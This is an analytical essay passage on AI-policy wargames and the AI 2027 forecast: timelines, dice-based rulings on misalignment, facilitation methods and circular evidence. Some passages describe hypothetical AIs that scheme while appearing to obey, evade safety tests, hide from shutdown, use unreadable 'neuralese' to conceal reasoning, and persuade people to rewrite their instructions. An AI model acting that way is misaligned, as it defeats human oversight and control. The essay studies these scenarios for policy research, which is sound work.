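An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose that training an AI has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers reduce the computing power for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by only half, and further progress depends on the step that AI can't improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and observe that such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If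 the easy improvements soon run out, a game might need two frantic rounds followed by several quiet ones. The players could then make up for early mistakes, which they can't do if the AI goes straight to superintelligence.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't settle how fast it will progress either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave it 8%. They also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events and could both be right, since an AI might build its successor without each new generation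 arriving faster than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-amplifying progress begins when the feedback crosses a stability threshold, rather than at a particular level of intelligence, and that current evaluations don't measure how a better AI researcher affects the productivity of later AI development. A designer who opens a game with a superhuman coder therefore still has to choose a takeoff speed.

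The time players get also depends on how the designer picks one date from a range of forecasts. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, places loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the single most likely story, but puts the median at about 2030 or 2031. The median is later because surprises such as firm regulation can delay AI by more than a hardware breakthrough can speed it up. A game built around the most likely story will therefore tend to give players less time than one built around the median.

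### The case for a fast clock

Designers can defend a fast schedule by arguing that institutions are least prepared for one, so practising for it is most useful. Cunningham and colleagues give some support to the claim about preparedness. They expect that regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration, and that sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Smith and colleagues at RAND come close to the same defence. They think AI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policies made in advance, and they expect policy to develop through crises, for which officials can at least prepare. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, defends its starting point mainly as a prediction.

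A game used as a drill can be useful even if its timeline is unlikely, just as a hospital can practise for a power cut without expecting one. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency runs said the country would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. These would be worth having whether a crisis took nine months to develop or 36.

A game played on one assumed timeline doesn't justify claims about how AI crises tend to end. If designers choose nine months because they expect institutions to fail at that speed, they learn nothing new from the failure. They would learn more by running the game at several speeds to see where failure begins. If an inspection regime takes 18 months to build, designers already know that players can't finish it in a shorter game, but they can't calculate how long players will argue before they start to build. If most groups take two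 three-month rounds to agree, the regime needs 24 months, and the extra six months are a finding that emerged from play. That delay may depend on the schedule, because players who know that time is short may agree sooner.

Institutions may be no better prepared for slow AI progress than for fast progress. A 36-month game includes at least one US congressional election, which a treaty would have to survive. It also gives a rival time to build a secret data centre and inspectors time to grow careless. A series of nine-month games would reveal none of these problems.

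Assuming a fast takeoff can also make haste look better than it is. The aggressive response that some Two Moonshots participants favoured would have required the government to bypass its normal processes. Those processes may well be too slow if takeoff lasts a year, but if it lasts ten, the government will have given up scrutiny, and perhaps provoked China, to save a few months it didn't need. Players whose game ends within the year never face the consequences of that mistake.

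## How does a game decide whether the AI is misaligned and whether a technical move works?

Even when players have enough time to act, the game still needs a way to determine what their actions achieve. A team may spend three rounds on safety research or try to hack a rival and steal its model weights, but the AI doesn't exist, so the result has to come from a die, a script or the facilitator. Near the end of a run, one such ruling can decide whether humanity survives in the game.

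### Setting the AI's goals

In the AI Futures exercise, a dice roll before the first round determines the AI's goals. Adler explains that the *AI 2027* team, like many AI researchers, believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. On this view, the first powerful systems may or may not share human values by luck, and the dice represent that uncertainty. A player in another run described the possible results as aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. Neither account gives the odds, so readers can't tell whether a self-preserving AI like Adler's is a rare result or the usual one.

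Because the AI has its goals from the start, the other players can try to discover them. In that other run, the AI wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. So the game needed a ruling on both what the AI wanted and how good the tests were.

Suppose half of the AIs in a game are misaligned, and a safety test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 100 AIs, 20 misaligned ones and 45 aligned ones pass, so an AI that passes has a 31% chance of being misaligned. If the test caught 95% of misaligned AIs, that chance would fall to about 5%. Whether players look careless or sensible for deploying an AI after a clean test therefore depends on the test's accuracy, which they may not know.

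Intelligence Rising uses a dice roll to decide whether an AI is safe, made only when a team has built the most advanced AI and wants to use it. The result isn't set before then, so a team can't run a test in the second turn and learn that its system will be dangerous. It can improve its odds by doing safety research, which is part of the game's technology tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies racing for the most advanced AI often neglect this research until the end, then hurry to complete what is missing before they deploy. War makes a safe result less likely, partly because it destroys safety research and gives everyone a reason to rush.

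The published accounts of the game don't specify what number a team needs to roll or how much each piece of safety research helps. Avin and colleagues come closest to giving odds in a sample ending from an early free-form run. It is set in 2035, when sources confirm to the *New York Times* that AGI exists, and their confidence that it is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. In a later online run, China's team chose to spend years validating its system. The facilitator then rolled a ten-sided die, and the system turned out to be safe.

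Without these numbers it is hard to judge how reckless the players were. Suppose a team's chance of a safe system starts at 50%. Two safety projects raise it to 60% if each adds five percentage points, and to 90% if each adds 20. A company that skips both projects might gain a turn on its rivals, but it gives up only 10 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

Some risk remains however careful the players are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that even when every party keeps to an agreement to wait for very high confidence in safety, the final narrative typically still requires a dice roll. That is a premise about how well anyone can verify an AI system. The players decide whether to roll at all. In almost every game the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to delay, and no team delayed for safety reasons.

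In a scripted game, the designers decide in advance what has gone wrong, so luck plays no part. RAND's Day After AGI games work this way, and RAND describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the path to a future transformed by AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the same method. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a crisis that involved AI.

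Scripting a crisis helps researchers compare groups. If two groups respond differently to the same scripted crisis, it can't be because one of them rolled a safer AI. But the comparison can't show that better safety research would have prevented the crisis.

Some games combine a script with open play. In one that Contrary Research made for a retreat, five teams play in a world based on *AI 2027*. The players start with a trajectory in which people discover in late 2027 that the most advanced AI has been scheming against its creators while appearing to obey them. Under the rules, the teams' actions will change this trajectory.

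### Separate rolls

Intelligence Rising often ends with more than one team building the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each of those teams rolls separately for safety, and if any system is unsafe, the ending is bad. With n builders, each of whose systems is safe with probability p, the chance of a bad ending is:

1 − pⁿ

If p is 0.8, for example, one builder gives a 20% chance of a bad ending, two give 36% and three give 49%, even though every builder is equally careful in all three cases. Crowded races therefore end badly more often partly because there are more dice rolls. To bring the risk with three builders down to 20%, each would need a system that was about 93% likely to be safe.

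The rule also limits what a single careful company can do. If one of the three builders makes its system perfectly safe and the other two stay at 80%, the chance of a bad ending is still 36%, compared with 27% if all three improve from 80% to 90%. Shared safety work does better in this example because of the rule, before any player has argued for cooperation.

Rolling separately for each company assumes that their failures are independent. Real AI companies hire each other's staff and learn from each other's research, so they might well make the same mistake. If all three rely on one safety technique that either works for everybody or fails for everybody, the game should use a single roll, and the chance of a bad ending is 20% however many companies build the system. If there is a 50% chance that they share such a technique, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance of a bad ending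 is about 34%.

One system's failure can also make another's less likely. Players of Intelligence Rising poach researchers from one another, and if the number of good safety researchers is fixed, one company's system becomes safer as another's becomes more dangerous. In the extreme case, where no two systems are ever unsafe together, the chance that at least one of the three is unsafe rises to 60%. So if each system is rated 80% safe, the chance of a bad ending can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how the failures are related.

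A different premise is that one unsafe system can ruin everything. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a run based on *AI 2027*, played in Washington, in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down worldwide. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players never acted out what it did next. In the discussion at the end, they largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so the loss came from their shared judgement about superintelligence.

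The players had also switched off every other AI that might have competed with it. People disagree about how much that matters. The same piece cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has discussed the assumption that aligned AIs could fight for control as effectively as rogue ones. The outcome would then depend largely on how many AIs were on each side. A designer who accepted a strong version of this view might write the opposite rule, under which one safe system can contain all the unsafe ones and the ending is bad only if every system is unsafe.

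| Builders, each 80% likely to be safe | Separate rolls; one unsafe system ruins the ending | One shared roll | Separate rolls; one safe system saves the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | 0.2% |

Extra builders add to the danger in the second column, make no difference in the third and protect people in the fourth. The players can't discover which column describes the real world, because the designers choose the column before play.

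Designers also have to decide what counts as one system. Intelligence Rising has one roll per team, which in effect treats all the copies of a team's AI as safe or unsafe together. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* disputes this. It predicts that somebody's copy of a superintelligent AI is practically certain to go rogue unless people change course, and it objects to arguments that treat misbehaviour about 1% of the time as acceptable. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of going rogue, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies does so, and a 99% chance with 500 copies. If one rogue copy is fatal, humanity would almost never survive a game with 500 copies.

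In one AI Futures run, the players allowed for thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, but the five largest groups held about 90% of the computing power, so a handful of AIs took most of the actions that mattered. The distribution of computing power is therefore another premise that strongly affects how a game ends.

### Free, rigid and matrix adjudication

Military officers have argued about how to judge moves since the early 19th century. The U.S. Army War College (2026) recounts how Lieutenant von Reisswitz presented a wargame called Kriegsspiel to the chief of the Prussian General Staff. Many professional soldiers liked it, but others resisted its burdensome rules. Reformers then developed Free Kriegsspiel, in which directors used their expertise instead of charts and tables. This brought a new complaint: "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

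The theft of an AI model's weights shows how the methods differ. Under rigid adjudication, a printed table might specify that an attacker with seven points of cyber power succeeds against a defender with four on a roll of three or more, a 67% chance on a six-sided die. Players can check the rule before they act, and every facilitator will apply it the same way. But if the table is wrong, every run will repeat the error, and players may work to collect points that correspond to nothing in the real world.

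Under free adjudication, a facilitator might let a team that has bribed an engineer at the rival company succeed where a clumsier attack would fail, even if the table gives both the same odds. The drawback is that another facilitator might think the engineer was bound to be caught.

Matrix adjudication is a compromise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as using a matrix to compare the resources each side has or commits to an action. For the theft, a facilitator might compare the attackers' hackers, inside informant and computing power with the defenders' security staff and isolated networks, then turn the comparison into odds. Air Force Times' *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* uses the term more loosely, for a quick role-play in which an expert facilitator judges the actions players propose. A reader who knows only that a game used matrix adjudication therefore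 can't tell how its odds were set.

Intelligence Rising combines fixed scores and dice with considerable free judgement. Avin and colleagues report that results in its early, unstructured version depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", sometimes with help from a random number generator. They tried to improve that model by keeping up with AI research, and in the debrief they asked players to record any disagreement with the facilitator's rulings on actions.

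Later facilitators still resolved the safety of advanced AI and the nationalisation of companies in different ways. When an American team tries to take over a company, for instance, the facilitator may require a stability check to represent opposition in Congress, a contest of soft power to represent a legal challenge, or both. If the team passes each test half the time, it could make the same arguments and succeed in 50% of attempts with a facilitator who requires one test, but only 25% with a facilitator who requires both.

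The facilitators regularly shared what they had learned with one another, which may have made their rulings more alike. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that differences between facilitators make the 43 games harder to compare, and that the facilitators' impressions aren't independent because they shared lessons. If all three say that a technical move usually works, they may have picked up that view from one another.

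### Theft, secret projects and persuasion

Late in Intelligence Rising, one alliance often leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power and can steal that research. Companies and governments sometimes pool their cyber power in defence, but even when this closes the gap, an attack can succeed on a lucky roll. Under the rules, therefore, no amount of pooled effort makes a secret completely safe. That may be realistic, but it means a company can lose its secrets without having made a mistake.

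The designers' expectations about technology also influence which attacks seem plausible. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that hacking will be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics and will frighten people before AI-assisted bioterrorism does, partly because AI is already improving especially quickly at coding. A facilitator who agrees will probably find an AI-run cyberattack more believable than an AI-designed virus.

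Secret projects are harder to adjudicate than theft, because the facilitator has to decide what someone failed to notice. When the parties in Intelligence Rising sign a treaty to slow AI development, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it will comply or try to defect. The facilitator also indicates how easy defection would be, based on how much effort the parties put into verification. Players decide for themselves whether to cheat, but the facilitator's estimate influences their decision.

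Those odds matter more when they apply every turn. If inspectors have a 20% chance per turn of finding a hidden project, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three turns. If stronger inspections raise the chance per turn to 50%, the chance over three turns rises to 88%. A disagreement about what inspectors would notice in two years can therefore decide whether a player sees cheating as a gamble or a likely failure.

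Facilitators don't always have time to think about such numbers. In one online run of Intelligence Rising, a company broke a treaty and openly pursued AGI. The facilitator wrote afterwards that the company could plausibly have hidden the project from the American government, and that dice should have determined whether it succeeded, but that the move had come as a surprise.

A player of an AI Futures game made a similar complaint in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. The player wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies but felt that the game master only had time for quick, ad hoc rulings. If 12 people each attempt two actions in a 30-minute round and the game master sets aside five minutes for rulings, each action gets about 12 seconds.

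Persuasion is also hard to judge, because a person has to play the persuader. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. If a player in his position tries to talk the president into surrendering control of the military, the game tests one human's ability to persuade another, which may understate what a superintelligence could do. The facilitator can instead rule that the AI succeeds, but that ruling is an assumption and may overstate the AI's ability.

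The player who described the run with the power-seeking AI came to think that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion before it became superhumanly persuasive. By that stage every important person would have an AI adviser, and the AIs could exploit conflicts between people. But the player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. A player quoted in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* also observed that assumptions about technology had a big effect on how a game went, especially assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasiveness appear.

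That timing matters because persuasion can undo precautions. In the power-seeking AI's run, players learned that an AI that follows its written instructions and accepts correction can still become dangerous if it persuades people to rewrite the instructions. If the facilitator allows such persuasion early in the game, alignment work from the first round may be useless by the third, but the humans may have time to stop if it is allowed only after superintelligence.

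### Language models as adjudicators

Language models can read long plans quickly, so they appeal to overworked facilitators. The U.S. Army War College describes a trial in which a few of its seminars used commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in a three-day exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Students submitted plans of about five to ten pages. Instructors gave the model the course material, the scenario book and both sides' plans, then asked it to identify where the plans conflicted and recommend an outcome.

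In this first trial the instructors did not tell the model what standards to use, so the model chose the criteria that decided whether students won or lost. It judged the plans on how well they balanced risk and decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces, and used alliances. These criteria happened to match the curriculum fairly well, but a student who didn't know them could only guess why a plan had failed.

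The instructors decided the outcome of major battles, and the model supplied the details, such as a report that a southern landing force had lost about 70% of two amphibious brigades. Such a precise number can mislead, because people had already chosen the result it describes. Instructors also corrected occasional fabrications and changed some outcomes so that students would face particular problems. That is reasonable in a class, but it would bias a study of how such wars end.

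The Contrary Research game gives its language model much more authority. Five teams privately submit up to three actions each round, and the model processes them together, narrates the result and updates the teams' scores. According to the rules, there are "no dice" and "no luck". That is doubtful, because a language model's output is usually partly random. The same submission may get a different answer a second time, and players don't know the odds as they would with a visible die.

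The choice of model can matter too. When researchers used language models in place of human players in a two-move wargame, the models' choices matched the humans' on about half of 21 possible actions. Some of the differences depended on which model the researchers used, and the models' aggressiveness depended on whether they were told to simulate a discussion or simply state a team's actions. These models were players, not adjudicators, but a model that is sensitive to wording in one role may be sensitive to it in the other. Until somebody compares several models' rulings on the same set of moves with experts' rulings, a model's ruling deserves no more trust than a facilitator's. It may deserve less, because players can ask a facilitator to explain a ruling and expect to hear the real reason.

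### Replacing guesses with measurements

When designers began building these games, they had to guess how well AI could hack or persuade. They can now look up some of the answers, at least for existing systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI, for example. In a hypothetical test of the kind a designer might use, AI models try to break into a simulated company network. A new model succeeds in 30% of runs and an older one in 6%.

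With those results, a facilitator ruling on a similar attack could start from evidence that it sometimes works. Turning the percentages into a rule would be harder. Suppose a round represents three months and an AI makes ten independent attempts in that time. The newer model, at 30% per attempt, would succeed at least once 97% of the time, and the older model, at 6%, would do so 46% of the time. A facilitator who used 30% as the newer model's chance for the whole round would make it look less dangerous than the older one. Real attempts are also not independent, because a defence that stops the first attack may stop the others.

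In many games, the most important move is for an AI to steal weights from a company whose security staff are watching for it and have AI systems of their own. An attack on a simulated target doesn't show how often that would work. Measured figures can also become outdated. In the imaginary test, a designer who had set the odds at 6% would have to revise them as soon as the newer model appeared.

In some experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, the AI was more persuasive. A facilitator therefore no longer has to assume that an AI can persuade better than people, at least in some settings. This partly answers players who doubted the persuasive AIs in their games.

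People in a persuasion experiment usually have little at stake, while a president deciding whether to hand over military authority has advisers, rivals and a great deal to lose. An AI's measured advantage over human persuaders may not carry over from one setting to the other. Suppose an AI persuades 30% of people in an experiment where humans persuade 10%. If a trusted human adviser already persuades the president half the time, the AI can't triple that rate, because the result would be 150%. A facilitator would need to know how the advantage changes with the stakes and the listener's suspicion, and what happens when several AIs argue for different things.

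If AI can already out-persuade people in some conversations, as these experiments suggest, a rule that lets a very persuasive AI take control of everyone important leaves out several steps. The AI also needs private access to those people, their continuing trust, and a goal that would lead it to use them. Today's systems may lack the goal, so the absence of a takeover so far doesn't prove the rule wrong, but it gives the facilitator a reason to ask how the AI meets those conditions before ruling that it has won.

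Measurements of existing systems can't show what a superhuman one could do. Extrapolating from weaker systems doesn't show whether persuasion levels off once people become wary, or whether a superintelligence would find methods of attack that no human tester has thought of. A facilitator can use current results as a lower bound on ability if the test conditions resemble those in the game, but can only guess at the upper bound.

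Misalignment is the hardest of these premises to measure. The rate of unrequested attacks in a test, for example, would be a poor estimate of the chance that an AI is misaligned. An AI can exceed its instructions because it pursues a narrow task too eagerly, without seeking power. The power-seeking AI in the AI Futures run avoided the flagrant actions that safety tests look for, so it could have scored zero on such a test even though it was the AI that the players most needed to stop.

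## Is a game built on a published forecast circular?

Designers who can't measure a premise can borrow it from a forecast. The AI Futures exercise takes its opening scene and pace from *AI 2027*, which the project published in April 2025. According to its introduction, the forecast itself drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback and one author's experience at OpenAI. Most runs of the AI Futures exercise end in superintelligence, but they aren't independent support for the forecast, because the exercise starts from premises that the forecast supplied and that earlier games helped to shape.

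### Which games informed the forecast

Most of the runs in the AI Futures Project's summary of how games end probably took place before its scenario was finished. The scenario's introduction gives "approximately 25" as the number of exercises that informed it, which is compatible with the "more than a dozen" in the credits on the project's *About Us* page. Further down, that page gives "over 30 iterations" as the total number of runs the project has held, which probably includes the earlier 25. Those earlier runs helped to shape the forecast, so they can't be fresh evidence for it.

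The games probably influenced some parts of the forecast more than others. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They say that the research and the exercises forced them to be more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI, and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. The year came from a different source. Lifland explains in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The games may therefore have done more to shape what governments and companies do in the story than when AI reaches each level. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the authors haven't published a record linking particular runs to particular passages.

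The project defends the exercise's April 2027 start as the last point close to a robust prediction. But the authors say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because in 2027 AI begins to speed up its own development. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The exercise uses this one-year pace, which the authors call roughly their median guess. They think the change could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

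### What a run can support

A result supports a forecast if it is more likely to occur when the forecast is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

P(result | forecast true) / P(result | forecast false)

A reader updates her belief in the forecast by multiplying her prior odds by this ratio. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive on the *AI 2027* schedule, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then hears that a run of the exercise ended in superintelligence, as 80% of runs do in this example. The pace of AI in the game comes from the published scenario, so 80% of runs would end that way whether the forecast was true or real AI progress was about to stall. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.8, or 1, and her odds stay at 1 to 4 no matter how many such runs she hears about.

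An observation from outside the game can change her estimate. Suppose a real AI system passes some coding milestone on the date given in the scenario, and that this had a 60% chance of happening if the forecast is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Her odds that the forecast is right then double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

Players can bring outside knowledge to the game. The project's past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them objects that her company's models already do something the facilitator has ruled impossible, the others learn something about real AI, but she learned it at work and could have told them without playing the game.

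*AI 2027* also predicts what people will do, and a run of the game can give some evidence about that. In the story, a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down or race ahead by continuing to use an AI that may be misaligned. Suppose players race in 70% of runs if real officials would race, and in 50% if real officials would slow down. A run in which the players race then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which is weak evidence that real officials would race if the forecast came true. The game is a legitimate way to study how officials would behave in that case, even for people who think the forecast is wrong.

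If groups raced in the early exercises and the authors wrote a race into the scenario partly for that reason, the scenario already reflects those runs. A reader who becomes more confident in the forecast after reading the scenario, and more confident again on hearing that players in those exercises behaved as it describes, has mistakenly counted the same runs twice.

### Players who know the story

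The ratio of 1.4 assumes that players decide for themselves. Suppose instead that half of the groups have read *AI 2027* and act out its race ending, while the other half still decide for themselves. Groups then race in 85% of runs if real officials would race, and in 75% if real officials would slow down, so the ratio falls to about 1.13. If every group acts out the story, the ratio falls to 1, and the runs give no evidence of what real officials would do.

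Many potential players know the story. Almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, according to the project, and US Vice President JD Vance indicated in an interview that he had read it. People who agree to spend four hours on an exercise set in *AI 2027* are more likely than most to have read it. The story can influence players even if they don't copy it. A player who remembers that the race ends with AI killing almost everyone may vote to slow down for that reason, while a real official who had never read the story might vote differently.

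The facilitator can also bring the forecast's assumptions into the game. Lifland told AXRP that the authors spent some time trying to write a hopeful ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because the necessary assumptions about geopolitics were so hard to make. Players might make a real discovery by finding a route the authors had missed, perhaps by offering China something none of them had thought of. But a facilitator who shares the authors' view of what is realistic may rule that China refuses, and the idea would then fail because of the same assumptions that kept it out of the forecast.

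A forecast can also change the behaviour it predicts. In the race ending, AI systems stop reasoning in English and use "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, which makes their scheming much harder to notice. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander hopes that researchers deciding whether to use neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. If they remember and refuse, players drawn from the same companies may refuse too. The forecast would then be less accurate, but the game would be a good guide to what those researchers do, because the forecast had influenced both groups.

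### Where the dates came from

Support for the forecast therefore has to come from outside the games. The most obvious source is the quantitative forecasts that the authors published with the scenario, which cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Not all of these came before the story, but Lifland says the estimates of computing power went more or less directly into it, as did the forecast of the AIs' goals. For the goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it a probability of only about 10% or 20%.

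The authors chose 2027 before they wrote the timeline and takeoff forecasts, which mainly explained their reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making its takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. He still considered 2027 the most likely year, and has said they would have rewritten the scenario if the modelling had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible.

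The model uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will appear. One extends METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and calculates when it will reach the length required for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that threshold at 10 years of human work, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

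The authors favoured the other method, which projects scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and then adds time for skills the test leaves out, such as handling large, complex codebases. The estimates of this added time are very uncertain. Inference Magazine points out that Lifland's 80% range for one of them was two weeks to 18 months, and his range for making the coder cheap and fast enough was one month to four years.

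The main criticism of the model came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It concerns the shape of the time-horizon curve. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. They gave a similar chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes

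4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. titotal observes that even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years, the superhuman coder would still arrive before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

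The two forecasters' thresholds show how much the curve matters. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the horizon needs about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold and a little over 16 to reach Lifland's. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, it reaches them after about 45 and 73 months. On the superexponential curve it takes about 29 and 37. Lifland requires a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic does, yet this delays the coder by only eight months. (These figures leave out the model's allowance for AI speeding up AI research, which brings the dates closer still.)

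The authors' main argument for the curve was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, so an AI that could manage a month's work might need few new skills to handle longer tasks. Titotal doubts this, partly because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. Inference Magazine called the argument a weak basis for such a consequential conclusion. It said the curve has AI advancing during 2026 from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months. The reviewer expected very good coding agents soon, but thought a superhuman coder could arrive any time between 2027 and 2035.

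Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of titotal's points. They dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical path, and paid titotal $500. They disagreed that the model was too weak to support their conclusion. By then Lifland had updated the model and its medians had moved to 2029 and 2030, but it still gave superhuman coders a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They conceded that someone who ruled out the superexponential curve should consider this significantly less likely, though still more than 10% likely if that person accepted the rest of the model.

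Readers disagreed about how damaging titotal's critique was. *The practical value of flawed models* reports having already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code, because such growth looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that it demands too close a match with past data in several places. That objection seems fair, since no past data can show how an AI will handle a year-long project before one has tried. But the lack of such data also means that the early dates depend heavily on the forecasters' judgement about the curve. METR's measurements are independent of the scenario and the game, but the people who wrote the scenario chose the curve.

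### The forecast's record

Real events provide a better check because they can differ from the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. In a later comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, they added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast.

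The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category. The result also depends on which version of the forecast is used. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical path from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error. Readers who had relied on that graph would conclude that AI was well behind schedule.

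In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become about 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, so their own estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This record is evidence against the scenario's exact dates, and also against the expectation that AI progress would stall in 2025. It isn't yet much evidence about the part of the story that players act out, because the graded predictions cover a year in which people still did most AI research, while the exercise begins when AI takes over the coding. The record also can't settle whether the AI is misaligned. One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's post remarked that alignment is, for now, claimed rather than measured.

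The forecast's dates have kept changing. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was METR's new version of its time-horizon measurements. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, with somewhat more confidence.

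The authors also differ on takeoff speed. When they graded their predictions, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. A game at Lifland's pace would therefore give players roughly twice as long to act.

### Companies and governments in 2026

Some of the scenario's claims about the main actors can also be compared with the events of 2026. Its leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found the real race closer, with a lead of perhaps zero to two months. With the scenario's larger lead, a president in the game can stop most of the danger from American companies for a while by stopping OpenBrain. If several companies were level, the president would have to deal with the others within weeks of stopping one.

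*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* also criticizes the story for nearly dropping every American competitor except a company resembling OpenAI, and for making the Chinese AI misaligned in both endings while the American one might be aligned. As a result, making AI safe and making America win become nearly the same goal. An exercise that opens with one American company and one Chinese thief encourages players to think the same way, though they don't have to.

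In the scenario, the trailing companies ask for regulation to slow the leader because they are losing. In September 2026, by contrast, the calls for restraint came from leading companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed, the news agency ANI reported that month. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. In the scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive instead responds to signs of misalignment by proposing extra safety training while work continues at almost full speed.

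The US government has behaved more like its counterpart in the story. President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the safety accord he signed with six technology companies is voluntary. This fits the project's expectation that governments won't intervene in a major way before someone automates research engineering. Relations with China match the story less well. Chinese overtures about arms control lead nowhere in the story, but Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence.

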